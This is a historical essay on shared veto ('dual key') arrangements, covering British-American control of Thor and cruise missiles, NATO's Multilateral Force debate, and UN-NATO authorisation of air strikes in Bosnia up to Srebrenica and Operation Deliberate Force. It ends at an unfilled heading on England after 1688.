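The United States supplied Britain with 60 Thor missiles, each able to carry a 1.44-megaton warhead about 1,500 miles. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958), signed on 22 February, gave Britain the missiles and the job of operating them, but left the warheads in "full United States ownership, custody and control". The two governments would decide jointly whether to launch. Two days later, Duncan Sandys, the minister of defence, told MPs that this meant a "joint positive decision", and stressed that governments would make it, not military commanders (Hansard, 1958). If the decision had to be positive, either government could veto a launch by not responding.

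The Americans wanted to limit how freely a veto holder could refuse. According to the historians Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, the Americans would not deploy the missiles unless the agreement referred to Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the reference but added that the two governments would decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time". Neither government had to agree to a launch, though one that refused after a Soviet attack would have had to reconcile its refusal with the treaty.

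Orders reached the missile sites through two chains of command, one from the Air Ministry in London and one from Strategic Air Command in Omaha. An RAF officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Unlike the two officers of a Minuteman crew, these officers answered to different governments, either of which might oppose a launch.

The American veto was easier to bypass than the British one. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault on every Thor. Another launch officer recalled that looking for ways past the dual key was "a game we all played". The Americans never fitted Thor with coded locks (permissive action links). Twigge and Scott think a British crew could perhaps have armed its missiles in a crisis, but they find it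 virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch.

American custody of the warheads also conflicted with readiness to launch. Planners first meant to store the warheads apart from the missiles, but fitting them would have taken 24 to 57 hours. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two sides agreed to keep the warheads fitted and have the missiles ready to launch in fifteen minutes. A memorandum to the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, objected that one firing key was now the only real American control, and that Britain, which held the other key, could claim "exclusive custody" just as plausibly.

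The Cuban missile crisis came closest to testing the arrangement. Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and missiles, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to fifteen minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The agreement required a joint decision to launch, but not to prepare for launch. Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision if that would help Khrushchev save face, but Twigge and Scott found no sign that Kennedy was interested. They also did not find that the missiles affected the outcome. The United States had an estimated 5,000 other warheads able to strike the Soviet Union, so this doesn't show that Moscow discounted a force that either government could veto.

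By then the British government had decided to retire Thor, and the last missiles left service in August 1963. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister of defence, gave as one reason that Thor was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent".

### A second centre of decision

Successive British governments claimed that Britain's independent nuclear contribution made NATO's threat more credible. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, made the fullest public case for this in January 1980, recorded in Hansard (1980). He said that deterrence depends on what the other side thinks. An American president would find it agonising to use nuclear weapons for Europe, and harder still once the Soviet Union could do equal damage to the United States, so Soviet leaders might gamble that he would hesitate. But Britain would decide separately, and an attack in Europe would threaten its survival more directly.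 Soviet leaders would therefore face "two decision-makers instead of one", and a greater chance that at least one would fire.

Suppose Moscow believed that, if it attacked, Washington would have a 50% chance of firing and London a 30% chance, and that the two decisions were independent. A jointly controlled missile like Thor would then have a 15% chance of being used, while the chance that at least one of two separate national forces would be used would be 65%. Separate forces would also increase the danger to a Soviet Union that had done nothing. If each government had a 1% chance of striking it anyway, the chance of a strike would be 0.01% under joint control and about 2% with separate forces. Pym saw an advantage in making the risk to Moscow "less calculable", but the same uncertainty would have weakened Moscow's assurance that it would be safe if it didn't attack.

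The argument also depends on London being willing to fire when Washington is not. If Britain would only follow the Americans, the second centre adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%. The Ministry of Defence's *Britain's Strategic Nuclear Force* (1980), which explained the choice of American Trident missiles to replace Polaris on British submarines, conceded that the decision would be no less agonising for Britain. It answered that even a small force could do immense damage, since one Polaris submarine carried more explosive power than all the munitions used in the Second World War. It also insisted that Britain needed strategic weapons, because an enemy could overwhelm a country that had only short-range ones. Washington supplied the missiles but had no veto over launch, because the British government alone made the final decisions on using the force.

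British ministers took care not to call the Americans unreliable. They attributed the doubt to Moscow, and Pym said he did not doubt the American commitment himself. A historical survey from the British Academy finds that the second-centre argument was in use by the 1960s. It finds hardly any trace in British records of what it calls "straight Gaullisme", the belief that a great nation should not put its ultimate trust in anyone else.

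Britain's decision to buy F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission has revived the argument for a second centre of decision-making. The foreword to Jinks's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint*, a Policy Exchange report, links the two. But the aircraft would carry an American warhead, and if the United States keeps custody of it, as it did with Thor, Britain could refuse to use the weapon but couldn't decide alone to use it.

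### The French objection and McNamara's reply

French leaders openly voiced the doubt that the British attributed to Moscow. President Charles de Gaulle doubted that any American president would sacrifice American cities to save European ones once Soviet missiles could reach the United States. The strategist Pierre Gallois argued that a country can credibly risk nuclear war only for its own survival. A French missile that needed American consent would therefore have deterred the Soviet Union no better than the American promise it was meant to back up. The objection would hold even if the Americans were honest, because their interests would still differ from French ones when they had to decide.

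Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, replied in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. He called limited nuclear forces operating independently dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility. He argued that using a small force against a major nuclear power's cities would be suicidal, and that using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. He also wanted to avoid striking Soviet cities at first, to give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American ones, and an ally firing at Moscow on its own could ruin that plan. He soon clarified that he did not mean Britain's bombers, whose targets Britain planned with the Americans.

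McNamara charged that France's nuclear force was both a weak deterrent and a danger. These charges are in tension, since a force that nobody expects France to use isn't much of a danger. Both can be true if the chance of use is too small to protect France reliably but large enough to wreck an attempt to limit a war. His stronger point was that Washington could not assure Moscow that a government it did not control would spare Soviet cities.

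France's own plans for its allies were open to the same objection France had raised. Kustnetsov, in *The Multilateral Force debates*, describes de Gaulle's offer to let West Germany take part in the French strike force, with German conventional troops alongside a French nuclear arsenal. If Paris kept the decision to fire, the Germans would have had to trust France to risk French cities for German ones.

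### The Multilateral Force

The United States instead proposed giving its allies a share in a common force. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, traces the idea to European doubts about the American guarantee after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. In December 1962 Kennedy and Macmillan agreed at Nassau to work towards a multilateral force within NATO. According to a chronology from the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), they made France a similar offer, which it declined in January 1963.

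According to Time's *NATO*, the Multilateral Force (MLF) would have had 20 surface ships with Polaris missiles and crews from several countries. The United States would keep a veto at first, and an executive body of the participating countries would eventually take control. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the diplomat Livingston Merchant, who was about to sound out the Europeans, advised Kennedy that the United States did not need to give up its veto yet. Washington could insist on unanimity, which would allow every participant to prevent a launch.

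Unanimity would have left the American guarantee about as credible as before. The fleet could fire only if the president agreed, and a president willing to fire could already use American missiles without asking anyone. The ships would have added weapons, but Moscow would still have had to fear only strikes that Washington was willing to order. The extra vetoes would not have weakened the guarantee either, because an ally could have kept the shared ships out of a war but not the rest of the American arsenal.

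Removing the American veto would have answered the French objection, because the Europeans could then have fired the weapons when an American president would not. It would also have given West Germany a say in starting a nuclear war against American wishes. *Germany and MLF*, a 1964 article in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, reported that the German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up their veto. It also reported that some American supporters hinted at the opposite hope, that the allies would have the illusion of participation while the United States kept actual control.

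Some Americans thought the veto reassured Europe. A paper in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents in Washington, described unanimity as insurance that the United States would stay involved in European affairs, and warned that renouncing the veto would start a movement to push the Americans out. The same paper proposed letting members decide deployment, and perhaps targeting, without unanimous agreement. Another proposal, printed with Hoag (1963) in *The Evolution of NATO Strategy*, was to hold the ships back for a second wave of attack. Governments would then have more time to consult, but the ships would have to survive the first exchange.

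Many of the people who would have had to build or crew the Multilateral Force (MLF) did not believe in it. A limerick that circulated in Whitehall described three knights who hoped to deter an enemy from the back of one horse. Time printed the limerick and added that military Washington did not really believe in the MLF either. Field Marshal Montgomery told the House of Lords that a ship with a crew from several nations could not fight effectively. These complaints were more about mixed crews than vetoes, but like vetoes, they could weaken deterrence, because Moscow was unlikely to fear a fleet that NATO's own officers ridiculed.

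The MLF failed before any Soviet leader had to decide whether to take it seriously. France stayed out, and Time found only West Germany and Italy clearly enthusiastic among the eight countries in the working group. Britain's new Labour government preferred not to join. According to the US State Department, President Johnson told Prime Minister Harold Wilson in Washington in December 1964 that his overriding interest was full German participation in a force of this kind. The two sides exchanged papers on a British alternative, but NATO built neither that force nor the MLF.

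NATO eventually offered its members consultation instead. Martin (2012), an American retrospective on NATO's nuclear planning, argues that Washington misread what the allies needed and that the Multilateral Force "failed miserably", but says it led to the Nuclear Planning Group. Allies discuss nuclear policy in this group but have no veto over American weapons. NATO had already adopted the Athens Guidelines in 1962, under which the United States and Britain would consult the alliance before nuclear use if time permitted.

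### A British key for American cruise missiles

The question of a physical veto arose again in December 1979, when NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe if arms talks failed. Britain agreed to take 160 ground-launched cruise missiles, which the Americans would own and operate. The British government considered a dual key that month and rejected it.

A dual key would have let Britain prevent a launch but not order one. Its supporters, some of whom backed the deployment itself, pointed to Thor, the only earlier land-based missile system in Britain, for which London had held its own key. The Conservative MP Tony Marlow asked in 1981 whether Britain had physical control, and warned that without it future Soviet perceptions might lead to the country's annihilation. He may have meant that Moscow would be quicker to strike bases whose missiles London could not hold back, which is an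 argument from assurance. The junior defence minister Peter Blaker replied that Marlow was asking for "a finger on the safety catch, not on the trigger" (Hansard, 1981).

Blaker said the government had decided against two keys because of the cost. In Hansard (1983), the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, said two keys might require Britain to buy the missiles for many hundreds of millions of pounds and provide more than 1,000 people to run them. He thought this would be a poor use of money because he considered the existing arrangements for joint decision satisfactory.

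Ministers gave other reasons in private. The UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), the minutes of a meeting under Margaret Thatcher on 8 March, records the view that any dual key would deter less than a single key. The missiles were meant to tie the American strategic arsenal to Europe's defence. If the only American weapons able to reach Soviet territory were in the United States, a president might not dare to use them for fear of retaliation at home. Asking for a key would suggest that Britain now wanted to restrain the Americans rather than ensure they were ready to fight.

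That statement matches the hypothesis about second vetoes almost word for word, and it came from people who would have held one. But the loss was probably small. Suppose a president would use missiles based in Europe 50% of the time but missiles at home only 30%, and London would agree to a launch 80% of the time, independently of the president's decision. Even if London could block every missile in Europe, the chance of an American strike would fall only from 50% to 46%, because the president would use missiles at home on most of the occasions when Britain blocked a launch. The real loss would have been even smaller, because a British key would not have covered the missiles in other countries.

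The diplomatic problems were probably more serious. Italy would press for a key too, and West Germany had agreed to take missiles only if at least one other European country accepted them on similar terms. German politics ruled out even an indirect share in controlling weapons that could hit the Soviet Union. Ministers feared that a British request could bring down the whole 1979 decision and harm American cooperation over Trident. They also had critics within the Conservative Party, where some 35 MPs had signed a motion for a dual key before its sponsor, Alan Clark, withdrew it.

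### What "joint decision" was worth

Without a key, Britain relied on a promise that dated from December 1950, when President Truman told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that he would not use the atomic bomb without consulting Britain unless the United States was under attack. Truman refused to put this in writing. The National Security Archive (2005), in a history based on declassified records, describes later American efforts to avoid a firmer commitment. A communiqué of January 1952 said that using British bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", a qualification that allowed Washington to avoid a joint decision.

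In June 1958 the diplomats Robert Murphy and Patrick Dean worked out a secret procedure for reaching a joint decision. The president and the prime minister would confer by telephone if circumstances allowed. On short warning of an attack, commanders could send bombers towards their targets, but not past a set line without further orders. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) shows that pressure from Parliament helped to produce the agreement. The United States still refused to let Britain veto a rapid response to a sudden attack, even by forces based in Britain. One American official preparing for the talks saw that the British feared both that the United States would come to their defence too late and that it would drag them into a war of its own making, but a veto could help only with the second fear.

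During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy assured Macmillan that he would telephone before doing anything drastic. Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that this did not mean Britain would be consulted, because Kennedy would already have decided by the time he called. The assurance concerned American action against Cuba, not the use of British bases, but Caccia's advice shows how little an experienced official expected from a promised call.

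Thatcher (1983) described the joint decision over cruise missiles much more strongly, writing in a letter of 2 December 1983 that President Reagan had called the arrangements "tantamount to a veto" and that no launch from Britain was possible without the prime minister's agreement. This is hard to reconcile with her ministers' private case against a dual key. If the British government could already stop any launch, a physical key would have done little to weaken deterrence beyond damaging the impression of mutual trust. But if a key would have restrained the Americans further, the promise of a joint decision fell short of a veto. Officials in Washington were sensitive to the difference. In 1983 Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department complained that British ministers had begun to say "joint control" instead of "joint decision".

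The best reason to believe the promise was that a president could usually keep it without giving up much. According to the March minutes, a president who expected Britain to refuse had many other weapons under sole American control, and planners were unlikely to choose the British-based missiles for a first strike. The cruise missiles also could not leave their bases without active help from RAF personnel, and Heseltine planned to raise the British share of the guard force to as much as two-thirds. In a sudden attack, however, keeping the promise might have meant losing the missiles. Ministers wanted the prime minister's consent before the missiles dispersed from their bases, but accepted that NATO's supreme commander, an American general, might need standing authority to disperse them in an emergency.

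At the same meeting, ministers discussed treating any order to fire as invalid until the base had received the prime minister's consent through British channels. This would have given Britain something close to a veto without requiring it to buy the missiles, and they left the idea for further study. The last of the cruise missiles left Britain in 1991 under the 1987 American–Soviet treaty. No president had ever asked a prime minister to agree to their use.

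## Bosnia, 1993–1995: two organisations with a veto over air strikes

The British and American governments never had to agree on a launch, so their arrangements show little about how a shared veto affects a threat once an enemy defies it. The war in Bosnia offers better evidence. From August 1993, NATO could bomb the Bosnian Serb army only if the United Nations agreed. Officials called this the "dual key", as they had with Thor. Bosnian Serb commanders sometimes gave in to the threat and sometimes defied it, and one of them later explained why to the Bosnian Serb assembly.

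The war began in April 1992, after Bosnia broke away from Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces quickly seized most of the land they wanted and besieged several mainly Bosnian Muslim (Bosniac) towns. The United Nations Protection Force (UNPROFOR) was already in the country, mainly to help deliver aid. In spring 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other towns "safe areas", and in June it told UNPROFOR to deter attacks on them.

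The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, estimated that this would take 34,000 more troops. Boulden explains in *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR*, a study written on a NATO fellowship, that the Council instead chose a "light option" of 7,600 troops that relied on the threat of air attack. The threat replaced some 26,000 soldiers whom the Council did not expect to get.

### How the UN got a key

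The United States had no troops in Bosnia and wanted to bomb Bosnian Serb forces. Britain, France and other allies had thousands of troops there and feared that the Serb forces would take revenge on them. On 2 August 1993, after a long and bitter debate, the North Atlantic Council, in which NATO's member governments make decisions, agreed to prepare air strikes in case the "strangulation of Sarajevo" continued. In return, the governments with troops in Bosnia required that UNPROFOR, the UN peacekeeping force, approve any strikes. Boulden describes this condition as a form of protection that those governments obtained for their soldiers.

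Boutros-Ghali wanted a veto too. Some NATO members had proposed strikes at times and places of NATO's choosing, and he insisted on hearing from his own representative in the region first, because the UN was responsible for its people there. Under rules that NATO approved on 9 August, the first use of air power needed his authorisation. Air strikes then required the agreement of both the UN's force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe, each of whom also needed authority from his own organisation.

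The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) gives the fullest account of how UN officials used their veto. Kofi Annan, who issued it as secretary-general, had run UN peacekeeping for much of the war, so he was partly judging his own department. But he opened classified files for the report and accepted that the UN shared responsibility for what happened at Srebrenica.

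Boutros-Ghali distinguished close air support from air strikes. Close air support was limited and defensive, with aircraft attacking forces that were attacking UN soldiers. Air strikes were offensive and could hit targets far from the fighting for a wider military or political purpose. An air strike usually had a target chosen in advance, while close air support often meant finding a particular tank before it moved.

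In 1995 a request for close air support from the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica had to go first to a sector headquarters in Tuzla, then to the UN command for Bosnia in Sarajevo, and then to Zagreb. There the force commander advised Yasushi Akashi, the secretary-general's special representative, who decided for the UN. NATO also had to agree. The term "dual key" therefore understates how many people could stop a request. If the three UN headquarters and NATO each approved 80% of justified requests, independently of one another, all four would approve only 41% of them.

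The process could also be slow. UNPROFOR made its first request on 12 March 1994, when a Serb tank was shelling Bihać, another safe area, and some rounds had landed near French peacekeepers. Officials took so long to approve it that no aircraft attacked. But on 25 May 1995, only 13 minutes after Akashi authorised air strikes, a NATO officer told him that six aircraft had hit their targets. Requiring two consents did not cause long delays if both organisations had already decided what they would do.

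The UN also kept its criteria for using air power vague. In 1993 the force commander warned that if he published the level of casualties that would trigger an attack, the warring sides could stay just below it. His warning conflicts with Schelling's advice to leave little room for judgement. Both points have some force here, because keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to exploit but also lets any reluctant veto holder say that nobody has crossed it.

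### Sarajevo, February 1994

The threat of air strikes seemed to work at first. In early August 1993, Bosnian Serb troops on Mount Igman were about to cut the last government-held road out of Sarajevo. On 14 August, five days after NATO approved the dual key, the troops agreed to withdraw from important positions there. The UN command in Bosnia attributed their cooperation at least partly to the threat.

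On 5 February 1994 a mortar round killed 68 people in Sarajevo's Markale marketplace. Boutros-Ghali asked NATO to authorise strikes against guns that the UN found responsible for attacks on civilians in the city. NATO agreed on 9 February and added an ultimatum. Bosnian Serb forces had ten days to move their heavy weapons at least 20 kilometres from the centre of Sarajevo or put them under UN control. The Bosnian government also had to put its heavy weapons under UN control. After the deadline, NATO would bomb any heavy weapons within 20 kilometres of the centre that were not under UN control.

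General Michael Rose, the British officer who commanded UNPROFOR in Bosnia, opposed this because he feared it would drag the UN into the war. On the day of the ultimatum he negotiated a ceasefire that also required both sides to pull back their heavy weapons. He believed the Serbs accepted at once partly because of the threat of air strikes. By the deadline both sides had withdrawn or handed over many, but not all, of their heavy weapons, and the UN command judged this enough to hold off the strikes. There was much less firing around the city for several months. Akashi later counted the episode as a skilful use of the threat.

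Russia may deserve some of the credit. A few days before the deadline, it moved its UN troops from Croatia to Sarajevo, apparently without telling the Americans. David Owen, one of the international mediators, thought this was what forced the Bosnian Serb commander, General Ratko Mladić, to act. But Owen also thought Russia sent the troops because it took the threat of strikes seriously, so on his account the threat still worked, though indirectly.

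The UN's veto may even have helped, because the Bosnian Serbs could expect their compliance to be judged by an organisation that did not want to bomb them. Schelling's "corresponding assurance" requires something like this. However, the settlement made later threats harder to carry out. UNPROFOR stationed several hundred soldiers in Serb-held territory to watch the weapons it had collected, and some observers warned that these soldiers could become hostages.

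### Goražde, April 1994

Bosnian Serb forces attacked the safe area of Goražde on 31 March 1994. Rose did not think that attacking the government troops defending its edge counted as attacking the safe area, and he spent ten days trying to arrange a ceasefire. UNPROFOR later concluded that the Serbs had used the talks as cover for their offensive.

On 10 April he warned Mladić that he would call for air strikes unless the attacks stopped. When the shelling continued, UNPROFOR asked for close air support. The pilots could not find the attacking tanks in bad weather, so American F-16s bombed an artillery command post instead, and the shelling stopped. When it resumed the next day, Akashi approved a second attack, and the shelling stopped again. Both times Mladić threatened UN personnel. On 14 April his forces took about 150 of them hostage, most of them soldiers guarding the weapons collected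 around Sarajevo.

On 16 April a Serb missile shot down a NATO aircraft that was trying to attack tanks near Goražde. NATO officers complained that UNPROFOR had made the pilot fly over the target several times to confirm that a tank was attacking. NATO's southern commander then told the UN that he would no longer approve attacks on tactical targets such as tanks, only on strategic ones. But Rose had already told the Bosnian government that strategic strikes would need a new Security Council mandate, so neither kind of attack was now acceptable to both organisations.

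Serb forces kept advancing, and on 22 April NATO threatened air strikes unless they stopped immediately, withdrew three kilometres from the town centre by 24 April, and removed their heavy weapons from a 20-kilometre zone by 27 April. Akashi negotiated an agreement with the Bosnian Serb leaders that included some of these demands. Their troops stopped advancing but kept about 15% of what people had taken to be the safe area. UN officials thought the Serbs had complied well enough to avoid strikes, but NATO was less convinced. The two organisations then agreed that either could propose air strikes, though both still had to approve them.

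UNPROFOR officials who reviewed the offensive concluded that the Serbs had advanced in steps, pausing each time to see whether NATO would attack. David Harland, a UN civil affairs officer in Sarajevo who later wrote the 1999 report, described a similar pattern at a meeting of former officials in The Hague. The record of that meeting, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), quotes him calling the Serbs "very, very responsive" to the level of threat they perceived from NATO, and probing further when the UN's mandate seemed too unclear to allow a serious threat. This suggests that they responded at each stage to how likely a NATO attack seemed, rather than assuming that two organisations would never agree.

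### The hostages of May 1995

General Rupert Smith, who succeeded Rose, was more willing to use force. After a Serb mortar round killed 11 people in Sarajevo on 7 May 1995, Smith asked for air strikes, but Akashi refused. Later that month, Bosnian Serb forces took heavy weapons back from the UN's collection points. On 24 May, Smith warned both sides that he would call in air attacks unless their heavy weapons stopped firing by noon the next day.

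This time Akashi consented, and on 25 May NATO bombed two ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. According to Boulden, it was the first time the UN and NATO had attacked targets not specifically linked to a violation. The Serbs kept shelling Sarajevo and attacked other safe areas, including Tuzla, where a single shell killed 71 people. After a second round of strikes on 26 May, the Serbs took several hundred UN personnel hostage and handcuffed some of them to likely targets. By that afternoon they had captured or trapped more than 400.

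UN and NATO officials both agreed to carry out the threat and did so within hours of the deadline, but the Serbs still did not comply. Akashi told Smith that, for the time being, the safety of UN personnel took priority over carrying out the mandate.

The Serbs released the hostages between 2 and 18 June. Mladić had asked the UN force commander, General Bernard Janvier, to sign an agreement linking their release to an end to air attacks. Janvier reported that he had refused, and the UN inquiry found no evidence of a deal.

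Akashi did, however, give the Serbs some reassurance about the heavily armed rapid reaction force that Britain and France were forming to protect the peacekeepers. On 19 June he wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, that the force would operate under existing peacekeeping rules. Bosnian Serb forces were still blocking aid to Sarajevo when he gave this assurance.

At the US Holocaust Memorial Museum conference, former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok said nobody had told him that the United States, France and Britain had decided on an unpublicised "bombing pause" that June. If they had, the UN's veto was not the only obstacle to air strikes, because NATO's most powerful governments had also become unwilling to bomb.

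### Srebrenica, July 1995

About 600 Dutch soldiers, only half of them infantry, were in Srebrenica when the Bosnian Serb army attacked on 6 July. That afternoon, after a tank fired on a UN observation post, their commander, Thom Karremans, requested close air support. The sector headquarters in Tuzla approved the request, but UNPROFOR's chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it because he thought it did not meet Janvier's criteria, which he understood to allow air power only as a last resort. When Karremans asked again on 8 July, the chief of staff discouraged him again, preferring to withdraw the soldiers. The Serbs took the post that afternoon.

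Some of Janvier's senior staff apparently agreed with these decisions, but Janvier and Akashi did not learn how serious the attack was until the morning of 9 July. Later that day an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no request for close air support, which was technically true because the requests had got no further than Sarajevo. When a UN official briefed the Security Council on 10 July, nobody at headquarters in New York appears to have known about the requests. The chief of staff could block a request by informally discouraging it, without his superiors ever having to refuse.

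On 9 July Janvier and Akashi ordered the Dutch to block the approach to the town from the south. They warned the Bosnian Serbs in writing that NATO would provide close air support if they attacked this position. Annan thought the message might have led the Serbs to believe that aircraft would protect only the UN troops, leaving Serb forces free to attack the Bosniacs. The Serbs later went around the blocking position, much as the force commander had feared in 1993 when he refused to publish his criteria.

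On the evening of 10 July, Serb infantry appeared above the town. Karremans asked again, and this time Tuzla and Sarajevo both approved the request and sent it to Zagreb. Janvier consulted the Dutch government, which said it would accept his decision even if the Serbs retaliated against the Dutch soldiers they were holding. Janvier postponed the air attack because it was dark and he thought Dutch infantry could stop the Serbs more effectively. Karremans no longer thought aircraft would be useful that night, but wanted them ready at six the next morning.

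Around midnight, Karremans told the town's leaders that NATO would launch a massive air strike at six if the Serbs had not withdrawn. The mayor did not believe him. Janvier had in fact arranged only for aircraft to be ready for close air support, which his headquarters would order once it heard that the attack had resumed. Annan's report describes the consequences:

| Time on 11 July | Events |
|---|---|
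| About 04:00 | Tuzla tells the Dutch that aircraft will be over 40 targets at 06:50 |
| 06:00 | NATO aircraft are in the air, waiting for a request |
| About 07:00 | Dutch soldiers shelter in bunkers, expecting air strikes |
| 07:45 | After learning that no strikes are coming, the Dutch apparently request close air support |
| About 10:00 | A request reaches Sarajevo, after a possible delay over an incomplete form, the wrong form or a broken fax line |
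| About 10:45 | Sarajevo says it is forwarding the request to Zagreb; by now the aircraft have had to leave for Italy to refuel |
| About 11:00 | The Bosnian Serbs resume their attack |
| 12:17 | Akashi approves close air support |
| 14:07 | A Serb flag flies over the southern end of the town |
| About 14:40 | Two NATO aircraft drop two bombs |

Janvier and Akashi regarded the form they had received on 9 July as a standing request, so they considered the new paperwork unnecessary. After the bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to shell the refugees and kill their Dutch captives. The Dutch defence minister telephoned Akashi to ask him to stop the air attacks, and Akashi stopped them. Bosnian Serb forces then murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

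Relying on the UN's promise to protect Srebrenica, Bosniac fighters there had handed over weapons to UNPROFOR under agreements made in 1993. On 6 July 1995 their acting commander asked for the weapons back, but Karremans refused. One of his superiors later defended the refusal because protecting the enclave was UNPROFOR's job. The weapons could not have matched the Serbs' tanks and artillery, but UNPROFOR prevented the Bosniacs from using them while its own officers blocked the air support the Bosniacs were depending on.

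### NATO commanders and the UN key

Ten days later, ministers from NATO countries and Russia met in London. They agreed that an attack on Goražde would bring a firm and rapid air response, and that the dual key needed to be simpler. NATO approved the plan on 25 July and soon extended it to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. The plan covered military preparations that directly threatened a safe area as well as attacks, so the Serbs could no longer count on avoiding strikes by stopping just short of an attack. NATO's secretary-general, Willy Claes, added that the allies would not lightly discontinue strikes once they began, which made hostage-taking less likely to end them.

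Boutros-Ghali delegated his authority over air strikes to Janvier. Akashi also delegated his authority over close air support to Janvier, who could pass it on to Smith. NATO still needed the UN's consent, but civilian officials no longer had to approve each attack. Boulden points out that the officers who now held the UN's veto came from NATO countries. The two organisations were therefore more likely to make the same decision.

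On 28 August another mortar attack on the Markale marketplace killed 37 people. The UN quickly concluded that the Bosnian Serbs were responsible. Smith requested air strikes, NATO's southern commander agreed, and Operation Deliberate Force began on 30 August. NATO paused the bombing on 1 September for negotiations and resumed it on 5 September because the Serbs had not met its demands over their heavy weapons around Sarajevo. The Serbs agreed to withdraw the weapons in mid-September, and the operation formally ended on 20 September. The warring parties reached a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio, in November.

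The threat began to work after the UN loosened its veto, but the looser veto may not explain this by itself, because much else had changed at the same time. Smith had been removing peacekeepers from Serb-held territory so that fewer could be taken hostage. The rapid reaction force, which was not operational when Srebrenica fell, now had artillery near Sarajevo. Croatian forces had inflicted major defeats on the Serbs in Croatia and western Bosnia. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke was linking the bombing to a peace negotiation. Smith said at the conference that the soldiers and politicians had failed to work together towards a political end until August 1995.

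It is therefore unclear from Deliberate Force how much of the success came from changing who held the UN's veto. But the operation shows that a threat could work even though both organisations had to agree to air strikes.

### Would NATO have bombed alone?

Participants at the conference agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response. Srebrenica is strong evidence for this, because NATO had aircraft available but UN officers discouraged or postponed the Dutch requests until the town was falling. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, quoted Harland as saying that the failure to use air power contributed "very largely" to the fall of Srebrenica and the massacre, and that the UN's command structure was ultimately to blame.

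It is harder to know whether an earlier attack would have saved the town. Serb documents suggest that the offensive had limited aims at first, and that commanders decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing more easily than expected. So close air support on 6 or 8 July might have stopped them. But by the night of 9 July, Karremans thought air support was no longer feasible, because Serb artillery north of the town would respond with a barrage that aircraft could not prevent.

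On 6 August 1995 the Serb general Milan Gvero, a close aide to Mladić, told the Bosnian Serb assembly that Serb forces had entered Srebrenica "exclusively" because they judged that the international community would not react immediately. This is better evidence that an adversary discounted a threat than anything in the nuclear debate. Gvero may have been presenting a risky decision as a calculated one, but he was addressing his own side. He based the judgement on the lack of any international reaction in May, when Croatia captured Western Slavonia, a Serb-held area on its own territory. He did not attribute it to the dual key.

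The claim that the UN's veto destroyed the threat also depends on NATO being willing to carry it out alone. NATO makes decisions by consensus, so the governments with peacekeepers in Bosnia could block action in NATO too. During a Serb attack on the safe area of Bihać in November 1994, the United States proposed a much wider bombing campaign. The allies with troops on the ground refused, and the North Atlantic Council took no new decision. The Clinton administration considered bombing on its own but decided that the unity of the alliance mattered more. Removing the UN's veto would have made little difference because the same governments would have blocked the strikes in NATO.

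In other cases the UN's veto did make a difference. Akashi refused Smith's request on 7 May 1995, when no hostage crisis was under way. During the fighting around Bihać, NATO wanted to disable the Udbina airfield, which Serb aircraft were using to attack the town. UNPROFOR allowed it to bomb the runway but not the aircraft. NATO was then reluctant to attack targets near Bihać without first suppressing the Serbs' air defences, but UN commanders rejected suppressing them as tantamount to going to war. A veto holder can weaken a threat even while consenting to some use of force, by allowing only attacks that do little harm.

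NATO's veto also restrained the UN. In 1994 Rose proposed using aircraft against Bosnian government weapons that had violated agreements around Sarajevo, and NATO refused. The UN therefore could not have credibly threatened both sides equally.

Fear for the peacekeepers explains more of the UN's reluctance than the dual key does. In papers published by the National Security Archive, Smith described the Serbs taking UN personnel hostage partly to prevent air strikes. At a meeting in Geneva two days after the attack on Srebrenica began, Janvier described the UN troops in the eastern enclaves as some 900 potential hostages. The dual key made hostages more useful, because Mladić could stop an attack by putting pressure on the UN alone. But the soldiers belonged to national armies, and their governments would probably have felt the same pressure if NATO had held the only key, as the Dutch defence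 minister's call on 11 July suggests.

The veto did not reliably protect the peacekeepers either. The Serbs took hostages after air attacks at Goražde, Bihać and Sarajevo that the UN had approved. The veto could make the peacekeepers safer only when officials used it to block bombing, which meant failing to protect the people in the safe areas.

Without a UN veto over air strikes, NATO probably would not have threatened them at all in August 1993, because Britain and France would not have accepted strikes without some protection for their troops. The veto therefore probably helped to create the threat that moved guns away from Sarajevo in 1994. But when NATO approved the new arrangements in July 1995, Claes said they fell under existing Security Council resolutions, so governments could have asked Boutros-Ghali to give the UN's veto over strikes to his military commanders before Srebrenica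 fell.

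## England after 1688: Parliament's veto and the Crown's promise to repay

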